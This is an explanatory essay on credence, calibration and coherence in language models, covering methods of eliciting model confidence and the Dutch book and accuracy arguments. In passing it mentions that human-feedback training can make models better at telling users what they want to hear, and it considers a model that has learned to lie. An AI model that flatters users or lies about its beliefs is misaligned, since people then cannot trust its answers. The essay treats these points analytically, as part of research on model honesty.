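# Probabilistic coherence, calibration and acceptance thresholds in the beliefs of AI systems

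## What is a credence, and can an AI system have one?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers and statisticians developed the idea for people who bet, forecast and weigh evidence, and researchers now apply it to language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants. Suppose a user describes a mushroom to an assistant and asks whether it is edible, and the assistant's credence that it is edible is 0.8. The assistant's credences are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all, so its credence that the mushroom is not edible has to be 0.2. The assistant is calibrated if its credences match how often the claims are true, so 80% of the claims to which it gives 0.8 are true.

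The user wants to know whether to cook the mushroom. If the assistant replies that the mushroom is edible, it accepts that claim. Accepting a claim means treating it as true in assertion, reasoning or action, and an assistant can do that while its credence stays at 0.8. The acceptance threshold, t, is the credence above which the assistant accepts a claim, and a sensible t depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A threshold of 0.75 may be high enough for captioning a holiday photograph, but it is much too low for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. In that case, an assistant with a credence of 0.8 should abstain, for example by replying that it does not know. Confidence can therefore be unwarranted because a credence is higher than the evidence supports, or because the assistant accepts a claim whose probability of being true is below the threshold.

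All of this takes for granted that an assistant has credences and that somebody can find out what they are.

### From next-token probabilities to credences

At each step, a language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which estimates how likely that token is to come next. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are Language Models Rational?* why these probabilities are not credences. They attach to tokens, whereas a credence attaches to a proposition, which is roughly what a whole sentence expresses. They also measure how likely a token is to appear in a text, not how strongly the model believes something. A model asked to name the first US president may divide its probability between "Washington" and a longer description of the same man, a problem that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022)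 raise in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Each wording then gets a lowish probability even if the model has no doubt about who the president was. Conversely, a model gives "flat" a high probability as the next word in a flat-earth pamphlet whether or not it believes the earth is flat.

Hofweber and his co-authors bridge the gap with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts from the probability that the model answers "yes" to the question "Is it the case that p?", where p can be any proposition. Let p be the claim that the mushroom is edible, and suppose that "yes" gets a probability of 0.40. A credence of 0.40 would be too low, because the model can also assent in other words. Say that "yeah" gets 0.05 and "indeed" 0.03. The assent probability is the sum over all assenting replies, including replies several tokens long:

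as(p) = 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.48

This is still too low. The model may also reply in a way that settles nothing, for instance that as an AI it cannot give advice on foraging, and in this example such replies take up 0.40 of the probability. So the calculation needs the dissenting replies as well, here "no" at 0.09 and "not at all" at 0.03:

ds(p) = 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12

The credence is the share of assent in assent and dissent together:

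cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so for practical purposes Hofweber and colleagues allow an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no". In this example, it gives 0.40 / 0.49, or about 0.82. Only testing can show how close the approximation comes for a real model.

The definition doesn't guarantee that these credences are coherent. If the same model is asked "Is it the case that the mushroom is not edible?", the probabilities of its assenting replies might sum to 0.21 and those of its dissenting replies to 0.39, for a credence of 0.35. Its credences in the claim and its negation would then add up to 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues allow this deliberately, since they regard the match between assenting to not-p and dissenting from p as a requirement of rationality rather than part of what a credence is. They also limit the account to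 revealed belief. For a model that has learned to lie, the formula gives only the credence its answers suggest.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) reject the same formula, which they call the normalised bridge principle, because of the replies it ignores. It can safely ignore "triangle", which expresses no attitude to the claim, but "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" do express one. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out because they want to ask whether a model that replies "I am certain" has a credence high enough to justify the phrase, and the phrase should not already have helped to fix that credence. That reason seems right, but leaving the replies out can give a misleading credence. If a model puts 0.90 on "probably not", 0.08 on "yes" and 0.02 on "no", the formula gives it a credence of 0.80 in a claim that it would nearly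 always call improbable. There is no obvious way to fix this. As Keeling and Street point out, the probability of a reply and the confidence that the reply expresses are separate scales, and it is unclear how to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one number.

"Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model can give "yes" a different probability after each, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one wording. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats agreement across descriptions of the same event as a precondition of coherence. The laws of probability relate the probabilities of events, so they don't yet apply if the numbers attach to descriptions instead.

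### Whether there is a belief to measure

The formula gives a number for any language model, however it was trained, which is a reason to hesitate before calling that number the strength of a belief. Hofweber and colleagues think that for some models it isn't one. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas a person who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake. A model that has only been pre-trained has learned only to predict text. Its internal states work well when they help to predict the training text, and a false but simple picture of the world might help more than a true one. These states may represent the world, and even represent it truly, but they are not beliefs, because falsehood alone does not make them defective. The norms of coherence therefore don't apply to the model. Its training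 text contains contradictions, and a model that gives more than 0.5 to both p and not-p may simply have learned that text well. Hofweber and colleagues class such a model as arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational.

Further training can change the standard. Developers commonly adjust a pre-trained model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and training shifts it towards replies that earn higher ratings. According to this argument, if the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can be beliefs. Training on text selected for its truth might have the same effect, and so might adding a camera that makes the states respond to the model's surroundings. The norms of coherence apply to a model with such beliefs, so it can violate them.

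How closely human feedback ties a model to the truth depends on what raters reward. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the worry that feedback connects a model only to what the raters believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the same training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. They also resist the argument about text prediction, at least as other sceptics have made it, because they think it is a mistake to infer how a system reaches a goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains, some of the time, because it helps. A text predictor might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this. They deny that truth is the standard a text predictor's representations have to meet, but not that some of those representations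 may be true. The remaining disagreement is partly about how to use the word "belief". Someone who wants to explain a model's behaviour has little reason to withhold the word from a state that tracks the truth and guides the output. For the assistants that people use, the choice matters less, because their developers have trained them well beyond text prediction.

Researchers who evaluate models routinely attribute confidence to them. Keeling and Street defend one claim about what these attributions mean, one about whether models have credences, and one about how such credences are measured.

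They hold that researchers generally mean attributions of credence literally. The attributions concern directors, capitals and diseases, and not only which token follows which, so they cannot be shorthand for next-token probabilities. They are also more than a label for some usefully calibrated signal. Researchers who want honest models worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, and that worry makes sense only if there is some real confidence that the signal could match or fail to match.

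Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have credences. They mean real mental states that help to cause behaviour, not quantities that economists derive from a pattern of choices. One might infer such states from what models can do, such as finding their way through an environment described in text, but a command of statistical patterns in language might explain that as well. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. This shows that the information is present, but not that it takes the form of a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees. Keeling and Street are more pessimistic about measurement, because even if models have credences, the usual techniques may fail to track them, and attributions based on those techniques may be generally false.

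Herrmann and Levinstein would look for evidence of a model's credences inside the network. The classic ways to find out a person's credences are to offer bets or to pay for forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 or 0). Under that scheme, forecasters maximize their average payment by reporting honestly. A model cannot receive the money and may have no use for it. But researchers have full access to its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on, and they can train a probe, a small separate model, to decode truth or falsity from them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation found by a probe is belief-like to the extent that it satisfies four criteria.

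Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions where the model ought to do well. On its own this is too easy to satisfy. The computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that reached high accuracy on simple factual sentences, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the level of guessing. Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs be logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees, and that they stay the same when the sentences are rephrased. However, a probe could also pass by detecting some other coherent property, such as what most Westerners believe. Uniformity requires that the same decoding work for cities, numbers and job applicants, because otherwise nobody could use it where the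 right answer is unknown. There is some weak evidence against uniformity, since other researchers have found that the pattern of activations that marks truth can differ between affirmative and negative sentences on the same subject.

The remaining criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation to produce its output. To test for this, researchers can, for example, shift the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella. All four criteria can be met to different degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets them well enough.

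### How researchers elicit a credence

Most published figures on model confidence come from less invasive procedures. Elicitation means reading a credence off a model, and there are four common ways to do it.

The most direct method is to take the probability the model assigns to the answer. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. But a token's probability depends on all the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given on four question sets, held each answer fixed and varied only the text in front of it. The mean score was .149 when the answers followed the bare question and .732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability.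 The models look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set if judged by the lower scores, and overconfident in all 20 if judged by the higher ones. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced at the AI company Anthropic, adds a step. The model first proposes an answer, then receives the question together with that answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The credence is the probability the model assigns to "true". This method closely resembles the Minimal Assent Connection, applied to the model's own answers. The format matters here as well. Kadavath and colleagues got well-calibrated probabilities from large models on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labeled the options with letters, so that a single token could pick out each one. They also trained models to estimate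 P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability of answering a question correctly, estimated before any particular answer is proposed.

Asking a model to state a percentage requires no access to its probabilities, so this is the natural method for a commercial model that reveals only its text. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which shows the model the question and its own full response and asks how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the answer is correct. The paper then divides the result by 100. Keeling and Street object that the model's reply is randomly sampled, so another run may produce a different percentage. Averaging over runs partly addresses this variation, but it does not fix the problem Kim and Kang found when they gave models ready-made answers to rate, which is that the stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible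 wrong ones.

Sampling a model's answer to the same question many times gives an estimate of its credence that doesn't rely on self-assessment. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 independent runs, its credence in that answer is supposedly about 0.95. If it names Fincher in 40 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, its credence in Fincher is supposedly about 0.40. But the user's settings affect the spread of the answers. One such setting, temperature (T), divides the model's raw token scores before the model converts them into probabilities. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1, the more likely answer rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2, although the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, usually 1. They add that, even then,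 nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reflect its confidence.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of these methods on the same cases with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model well behind today's best. On 50 hard science questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the ranking of the methods could easily change, but all three correlations are low, and no method was reliable enough to be used by itself to decide when the model should abstain.

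### What a sceptic can still test

Someone who doubts that models have beliefs can still test the probabilities they produce. Testing calibration requires only those probabilities and a record of what turned out to be true. Testing coherence requires only the probabilities, so it can be done before the outcomes are known, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) stress in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

Researchers can also test whether a model's stated probabilities are related to its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should reflect all the information the model has about the diagnosis, so an observer who knows the probability should learn nothing more from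 the decision about whether the patient is ill. As the probability rises, the decisions should also shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Both conditions hold for a very wide class of roughly rational agents, so the test requires no assumptions about a model's preferences. The models failed the test because their decisions revealed information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

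In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one hidden number per case could account for many different outputs. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision, a bet or a choice under stated costs of error. Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief between 0 and 1 from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of comparisons correctly, where chance would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for small models, whose decisions changed with the framing. Models often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice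 was presented as a bet. In the best models, a single stated percentage had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined.

They also found that a credence may be a property of a particular conversation more than of the model. When Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, roughly half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning they happened to produce first.

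Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. In Keeling and Street's terms, the experiments support credences in the economist's sense, which summarise a pattern of choices, but leave open whether a corresponding mental state exists. Credences in this sense are enough for asking whether a model's numbers obey the laws of probability and, if they do not, what losses would result from acting on them.

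## Why should credences obey the laws of probability?

An assistant whose credence is 0.8 that a mushroom is edible and 0.35 that it is not has made a mistake, but the mistake is hard to identify because either number could be reasonable by itself. Philosophers have two main explanations, which apply to any agent, meaning anyone or anything that has credences. One is that an agent with such credences would accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. The other is that the agent could have had different credences that were closer to the truth however things turned out. Each explanation rests on an undisputed theorem, but people disagree about what the theorems show about belief.

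### The axioms

Take a finite set of propositions that also contains the negation of each member and the "and" and "or" of any two. Write c(A) for the agent's credence in A. The credences are coherent if they satisfy three axioms:

- c(A) ≥ 0 for every A.
- c(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not".
- c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

More familiar rules follow from these. Since A and not-A cannot both be true, and "A or not-A" is a logical truth, c(A) + c(not-A) = 1. If A entails B, then B is equivalent to "A, or B without A", so c(B) is at least as high as c(A). Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, describes a man who breaks this rule by being more confident that the Eiffel Tower is over 200 meters tall than that it is over 100.

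Few agents have a credence in every member of such a set, and a researcher may ask a model about only five claims. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found a test of coherence for these cases, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) also proves that it works. To apply it, we list every possible combination of truth values for the claims, writing each combination as a list of 1s for true and 0s for false. The credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of those lists, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. For A and not-A the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the coherent pairs are those that sum to 1, such as (0.6, 0.4) but not (0.7, 0.5).

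### The Dutch book argument

The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing in a 1926 essay that a cunning bettor could profit from anyone who broke the laws of probability. De Finetti developed the idea in 1937. If a ticket pays $1 when A is true and nothing otherwise, an agent with a credence of 0.7 in A should regard $0.70 as a fair price for it and be willing to buy or sell at that price. Pettigrew calls this link between credences and prices Ramsey's Thesis.

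Now suppose that the agent also has a credence of 0.5 in not-A. A bookmaker sells it a ticket on A for $0.70 and a ticket on not-A for $0.50, for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out $1, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose the agent money. If the credences sum to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain would sell the two tickets for $0.80 and then have to pay out $1.

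According to the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for any agent whose betting prices violate the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes bets that do this for each axiom. If an agent gives a logical truth only 0.9, the bookmaker buys a ticket on it from the agent for $0.90 and collects $1. If A and B exclude each other and the agent gives them 0.3 and 0.4 but gives "A or B" only 0.6, the bookmaker sells the agent the two separate tickets for $0.70 and buys the ticket on "A or B" for $0.60. The agent owes on the combined ticket whatever it wins on the separate ones, so it loses $0.10 in every case.

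The argument also needs the converse theorem, which says that no finite package of bets at fair prices can guarantee a coherent agent a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955. If coherent agents could also be made to lose for certain, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to be coherent. The theorem holds because, when an agent's credences come from a single probability distribution, each bet at a fair price has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. The expected gain of a finite package is the sum of the expected gains of its bets, so it is also zero. A package that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no finite package of these bets can do so.

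### Why a betting loss would show a fault in belief

One objection is that an agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it. It might even profit from its incoherence. The philosopher Alan Hájek observed that a bookmaker could buy both tickets from the agent for $1.20 and collect only $1. This sure gain ought to count in favor of incoherence if a sure loss counts against it. Hájek's remedy is to let agents accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would then buy the two tickets at $0.55 and $0.35, for a sure gain of $0.10. Any agent can now make a sure gain, but only incoherent agents accept sure losses. This answers the objection about sure gains, but it does not show why a loss that may never happen should matter.

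On a more promising reading, which its defenders trace to Ramsey, the loss is only a symptom of an inconsistency that exists even if the agent never bets. Ramsey complained that someone who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were presented. A ticket on A and a ticket on not-A are together worth exactly $1. The agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 would presumably pay $1 for a guaranteed dollar, yet it values the same dollar at $1.20 when somebody offers it as two tickets.

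This reading requires the pair to be worth the sum of the values of its tickets, which is not always true. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would leave him without the fare. An agent that considers the net outcome of all its transactions has even less reason to make each one just because it looks fair alone. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* raises this objection for the additivity axiom. The usual reply is to imagine stakes in units of whatever the agent values, so that the values add up. That is an idealization, and a person can have degrees of belief without satisfying it.

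The philosopher Brian Hedden attacks the price itself. He thinks that an agent should judge a bet by adding up the values of its outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome, even if its credences are incoherent. For the agent in the example, a ticket on A at price x is then worth

0.7(1 − x) + 0.5(0 − x) = 0.7 − 1.2x

This is positive only if x is below about $0.58, not $0.70. The corresponding limit for a ticket on not-A is about $0.42, so the agent will pay no more than $1 for the pair, and the Dutch book no longer works. Treating $0.70 as the fair price assumed that the agent's credence in not-A was 0.3, which is part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

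Pettigrew concedes that Hedden's rule is sometimes more sensible than Ramsey's Thesis. If an agent has a credence of 0.99 in both a claim and its negation, Ramsey's Thesis requires it to pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true. That would be foolish, and Hedden's rule limits the price to £50. But Hedden's rule also has strange results. Suppose two people both give zero credence to a dry day tomorrow, but one gives 0.01 to rain and the other 0.99. Under Hedden's rule, both should pay anything up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. The rule can also give inconsistent results. If someone gives 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, but only 0.2 each to rain with wind and rain without wind, then whether a bet on rain beats a bet against it depends on whether the calculation splits rain into those two cases. Pettigrew suggests a compromise that lets an agent with incoherent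 credences follow either rule. Its credences then permit a sure loss without requiring one, and he thinks this is already a defect.

Some philosophers have tried to remove the betting from the argument. David Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), held that credences justify certain bets as fair whether or not the agent would make them, and that incoherent credences justify sets of bets that cannot all be fair. He later restricted the claim to simple agents who value only money, and argued that the fault in such an agent must lie in its beliefs. But a credence cannot justify a price unless the agent values something, so the argument only shows a fault in the credence and the values together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books similarly accepts that if an agent's credences guide its choices in the standard way, incoherence is a defect in how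 it evaluates its options. That defect is serious in an assistant that recommends treatments or makes purchases, but this argument leaves open whether an agent that only described the world would have any reason to be coherent.

### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce, building on a result of de Finetti's, gave a reason based on accuracy. Credences represent the world better the closer they are to 1 for true claims and to 0 for false ones. The usual measure of closeness is the Brier score, which is (v − x)² for a credence x in a claim with truth value v (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better.

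People who evaluate models average the scores over claims, while philosophers more often add them up, which makes no difference when comparing credences in the same claims. If A is true, the agent with 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. If A is false, it scores 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 does better in both cases:

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
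|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

So the incoherent agent can know, without learning anything about A, that the credences in the lower row would be more accurate than its own. One set of credences dominates another if it scores better in every possible case.

The numbers 0.6 and 0.4 come from geometry. If we plot each pair of credences as a point, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent the two possible truths. The Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's point to the actual truth. The point on the line nearest to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4). The segment joining these two points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem, moving to (0.6, 0.4) reduces the squared distance to either end of the line by the squared length of the segment. That reduction is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the improvement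 in both columns of the table.

Predd and colleagues prove that this happens for a large family of scores. A scoring rule is proper if, for an agent with credence p in a claim, the expected score

p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x)

is lowest when x = p and at no other value, where s(1, x) is the score of a credence x in a true claim and s(0, x) its score in a false one. For the Brier score, the derivative of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² is 2x − 2p, which is zero only at x = p. A forecaster whose credence is 0.6 therefore expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and a slightly higher one, 0.2425, for announcing 0.65.

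Their theorem covers every continuous proper rule, where the total score is the sum of the scores for each claim. Every incoherent set of credences is dominated by a coherent one, and no coherent set is dominated. The proof measures distance differently for each rule, but the coherent credences nearest to the incoherent ones still score better in every case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) later showed that domination does not depend on adding up scores claim by claim.

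The argument depends on propriety. If the score were the distance between credence and truth, without squaring, (0.7, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) would both score 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if it is false, and no pair would do better than (0.7, 0.5) in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a worse case, with three claims of which exactly one is true. A credence of 1/3 in each claim scores 4/3 whichever is true, while a credence of 0 in each scores 1. On this measure, an agent would be more accurate if it were certain that all three claims were false, even though one of them has to be true.

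Defenders of the accuracy argument therefore need a reason to reject the plain distance that doesn't assume credences should be coherent. Joyce's original reason was that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". If changing a set of credences by some amount doesn't make it more accurate, changing it by the same amount again in the same direction shouldn't either. Patrick Maher replied that this supports only a weaker condition than the one Joyce's proof used, and that some measures meet that condition without making incoherent credences dominated. In 2009 Joyce argued instead that any coherent set of credences could be the right response to some evidence. Someone who knows that a three-way lottery is fair should surely give each outcome 1/3, so a measure that rates three zeros as more accurate whichever outcome occurs must be wrong. This argument is persuasive about lotteries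 but less secure as a general defense, because it has to rule out evidence to which an incoherent set of credences would be the right response, and a critic could say that this is the question at issue.

A remark of Ramsey's suggests another reason. Ramsey wrote that if a man has the same degree of belief that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, it is best for that degree to equal the proportion that are. Suppose that 8 out of 10 are unwholesome. With a credence of 0.8 for each, his total Brier score is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6, and no other uniform credence scores lower. If plain distance were used instead, he would score 3.2 with a credence of 0.8 and only 2 with a credence of 1, so he would do better to be certain. Robbie Williams and Pettigrew have shown that, if scores are continuous and add up over claims, the measures that give the best score to the credence Ramsey recommends are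 exactly the proper ones.

Ben Levinstein, building on work by the statistician Mark Schervish, also gives a practical argument for proper scoring rules. He scores a credence by how well an agent would do if it used the credence to make decisions, averaged over the many decisions it might face, and the resulting rules are proper. This argument loses some of the independence from action that made the accuracy argument attractive, but it doesn't rely on a hostile bookmaker as the Dutch book argument does.

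Even with a proper score, domination shows only that some coherent credences score better in every case, not that the agent should adopt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports an objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson about a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of heads. An agent gives heads 0.7 and tails 0.6. Every set of credences that dominates these on the Brier score gives heads something other than 0.7, and so conflicts with the evidence. The sensible correction is to lower the credence in tails to 0.3, but the corrected credences don't dominate the originals, because they score worse if the coin lands tails. One can accept this and still think the theorem shows that the original credences were defective, but the agent has to use the evidence to decide how to correct them.

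Different proper scores may also favor different replacements, so an agent that does not know which score is right might have some excuse for keeping its current credences. An agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 does not have that excuse. The coherent pairs that dominate these credences have a credence in A between about 0.588 and 0.608 on the Brier score, and between about 0.592 and 0.613 on the logarithmic score, another proper rule. A credence of 0.6 is in both ranges, though in other cases the ranges may not overlap.

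The accuracy argument also depends on the assumption that an agent's credences do not affect whether the claims they are about are true. Suppose a mind reader makes A true if the agent's credences are exactly 0.8 in A and 0.1 in not-A, and otherwise makes true whichever of the two claims the agent finds less likely. These incoherent credences are then more accurate than any coherent ones would be. Some philosophers conclude that coherence is not required in such cases, and others conclude that the accuracy argument fails.

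### Reasoners who do not know all of logic

Both arguments require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. No reasoner, human or artificial, can meet this requirement, because no general procedure can determine whether a sentence is a logical truth. If somebody knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which, a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than a guess of 0 or 1. But a bookmaker who knew the answer could make a certain profit by betting against somebody with that credence.

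One response is to count only losses that the agent could foresee. A credence of 0.5 in an unproved theorem is then not a fault, but credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A still are, because anyone who understands "not" can foresee the loss. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking made a related proposal, which was to judge credences against the possibilities that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, including some that are in fact impossible. Pettigrew has since adapted this proposal to the accuracy argument. The drawback is that coherence then depends on how much logic the agent knows.

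Another response is to treat coherence as an ideal that agents can approach by degrees. Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measured incoherence by how much a bookmaker can be sure of winning relative to the size of the bets. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) wants to apply a measure of this kind to language models, and divides the largest guaranteed loss by the total stakes. Each ticket in the example has a stake of $1, so credences of 0.7 and 0.5 guarantee a loss of $0.20 on stakes of $2, or 0.10 per dollar. The measure is 0.075 for the mushroom credences of 0.8 and 0.35, and always 0 for coherent credences.

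Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have argued that it can be worthwhile for a limited agent to become less incoherent even if it doesn't become fully coherent, and the example supports this. Moving halfway from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) halves the guaranteed loss per dollar. It also lowers the Brier score to 0.325 if A is true and 0.725 if A is false, which is three quarters of the improvement from moving all the way. But the direction of the change matters, because moving from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) would make the agent perfectly coherent and yet raise its score from 0.34 to 0.50 if A were true.

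These measures show how far an agent is from coherence, but not whether it could have done better. A credence of 0.5 in an unproved theorem loses $0.50 per dollar staked, five times as much as the credences of 0.7 and 0.5, although it is the more reasonable mistake. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, accounts for the limits on reasoning by limiting the bookmaker as well. Each day the reasoner publishes prices for logical sentences, revising them as it works. Traders, which are strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently, buy and sell at those prices. As Andrews notes, the reasoner must again be impossible to exploit, but here a trader may make some profit, as long as no trader with limited potential losses can make unlimited profits.

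A reasoner that meets this standard may have a credence of 0.5 in a hard theorem for a long time. But if a simple program can generate an endless series of theorems, the reasoner must eventually give new ones credences close to 1, even before it has proved them. Otherwise, a trader could profit forever by buying bets on them at low prices. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe an algorithm that meets the standard, and its credences become coherent in the limit. The standard is much more reasonable for a limited reasoner than requiring it to know all of logic at once. But it allows any amount of incoherence on a given day and sets no useful deadline for removing it, so a user who needs an answer today cannot rely on it.

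### Learning from evidence

The axioms govern credences at a single time. The usual norm for changing them is conditionalization. After learning E and nothing more, an agent should set its new credence in A to its old credence in A and E together, divided by its old credence in E. Suppose an assistant gives 0.1 to "the mushroom is edible and its flesh turns blue when cut" and 0.3 to "it is poisonous and its flesh turns blue". Its credence in blue flesh is 0.4. If the user cuts the mushroom and the flesh turns blue, the assistant's credence that it is edible should become 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

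Coherence at each moment does not require this. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* recounts Hacking's point that an agent whose credences are coherent both before and after a change is safe from any Dutch book based on either set alone, however it got from one to the other. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits the philosopher David Lewis with the argument that fills this gap by using bets at both times.

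Suppose that the assistant plans to change its credence that the mushroom is edible to 0.5 if the flesh turns blue. Before the user cuts the mushroom, a bookmaker makes two trades with the assistant, both at prices that are fair by the assistant's credences. The bookmaker first pays the assistant $0.25 for a ticket that pays $1 if the mushroom is edible, but this sale is canceled and refunded if the flesh does not turn blue. The bookmaker then sells the assistant a second ticket for $0.10, which pays $0.25 if the flesh turns blue. If the flesh turns blue, the assistant makes $0.15 on the second ticket. But $0.50 is now a fair price for the first ticket by its new credence, so it buys that ticket back for $0.50, losing $0.25 on it and $0.10 overall. If the flesh does not turn blue, the first sale is canceled and the assistant loses the $0.10 it paid for the second ticket.

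There is also an accuracy argument for conditionalizing. An agent that knows it will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive facts, and evaluates its future credences by a proper scoring rule, expects to score best if it plans to conditionalize. The theorems behind the betting argument also need substantial assumptions about which evidence the agent might receive, as Gallow (2019) stresses in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*.

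### What coherence permits

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and an agent is certain, for no reason, that ticket 417 will win. It gives that outcome a credence of 1 and every other outcome 0. These credences are coherent by de Finetti's test, because they exactly match one of the possible lists of truth values. No bookmaker can be sure of taking the agent's money, since the agent might be right. No other credences dominate them either, because their Brier score is a perfect 0 if ticket 417 wins. If any other ticket wins, their score is 2, while an agent with a credence of 0.001 in each ticket scores 0.999 whichever ticket wins. In a fair lottery the certain agent will do worse 999 times out of 1,000, but neither argument depends on how often an agent does badly. Andrews makes the more general point that the probabilities behind an agent's coherent choices could still be terrible.

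This agent violates a further norm, Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires credences to match the objective chances when the agent knows them. Here the chance is 1 in 1,000. The principle is much less help with most questions that people ask an assistant, because those questions have no known chances.

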